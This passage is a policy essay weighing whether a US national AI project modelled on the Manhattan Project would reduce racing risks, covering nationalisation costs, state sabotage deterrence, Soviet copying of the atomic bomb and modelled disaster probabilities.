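In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, which criticises the comparison with nuclear weapons.

The best safety argument for a national project is that it would have no domestic competitors. In Gan's model, companies hurry mainly because they are competing, and a merger would end the competition. A single project could also stop without an antitrust exemption or a new law. Some people on the left want public ownership for a different reason. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026) argues that AI is too dangerous to leave to oligarchs, and in a follow-up Ackerman opposed bailing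 out the owners. But the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone are worth about $3 trillion, so a special share with a veto would cost the government much less.

A national project might also provoke an attack or a rival project. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state threatened by a rival's attempt to monopolise superintelligence may sabotage the project, using anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, which Katzke and Futerman also warned of. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to deter states from attempting such a monopoly, and call the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see into them.

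Private projects could provoke sabotage too if they came close to superintelligence. But a national project would make a country's intentions clearer, and if it were secret, rivals would have to guess how far it had got. Secrecy about the American atomic bomb helped alert the Soviet Union to the project and didn't prevent it from copying the bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one. Spies later passed American designs to the Soviet Union, which tested its copy in 1949.

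The safety benefit of a merger depends on whether a foreign rival is already racing. If three American companies have an enmity of 0.4 towards each other and no Chinese developer is close enough to matter, their chance of disaster is 17% under the table's assumptions. If they merge and China responds with a serious project of its own, the chance rises to 50%. Rendall and colleagues' doubt that China is racing to superintelligence therefore counts against an American national project. Anyone who thinks China is already racing as hard as it can has less reason to worry about provoking it.

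A national project would also reduce the number of competitors only if it replaced the companies. The Manhattan Project had no commercial rivals because there was no commercial market for atomic bombs. But hundreds of millions of people use AI models, and a government would find it hard to take those models away or stop companies from improving them. If the companies continued developing AI, a national project would add another competitor, this one with military backing.
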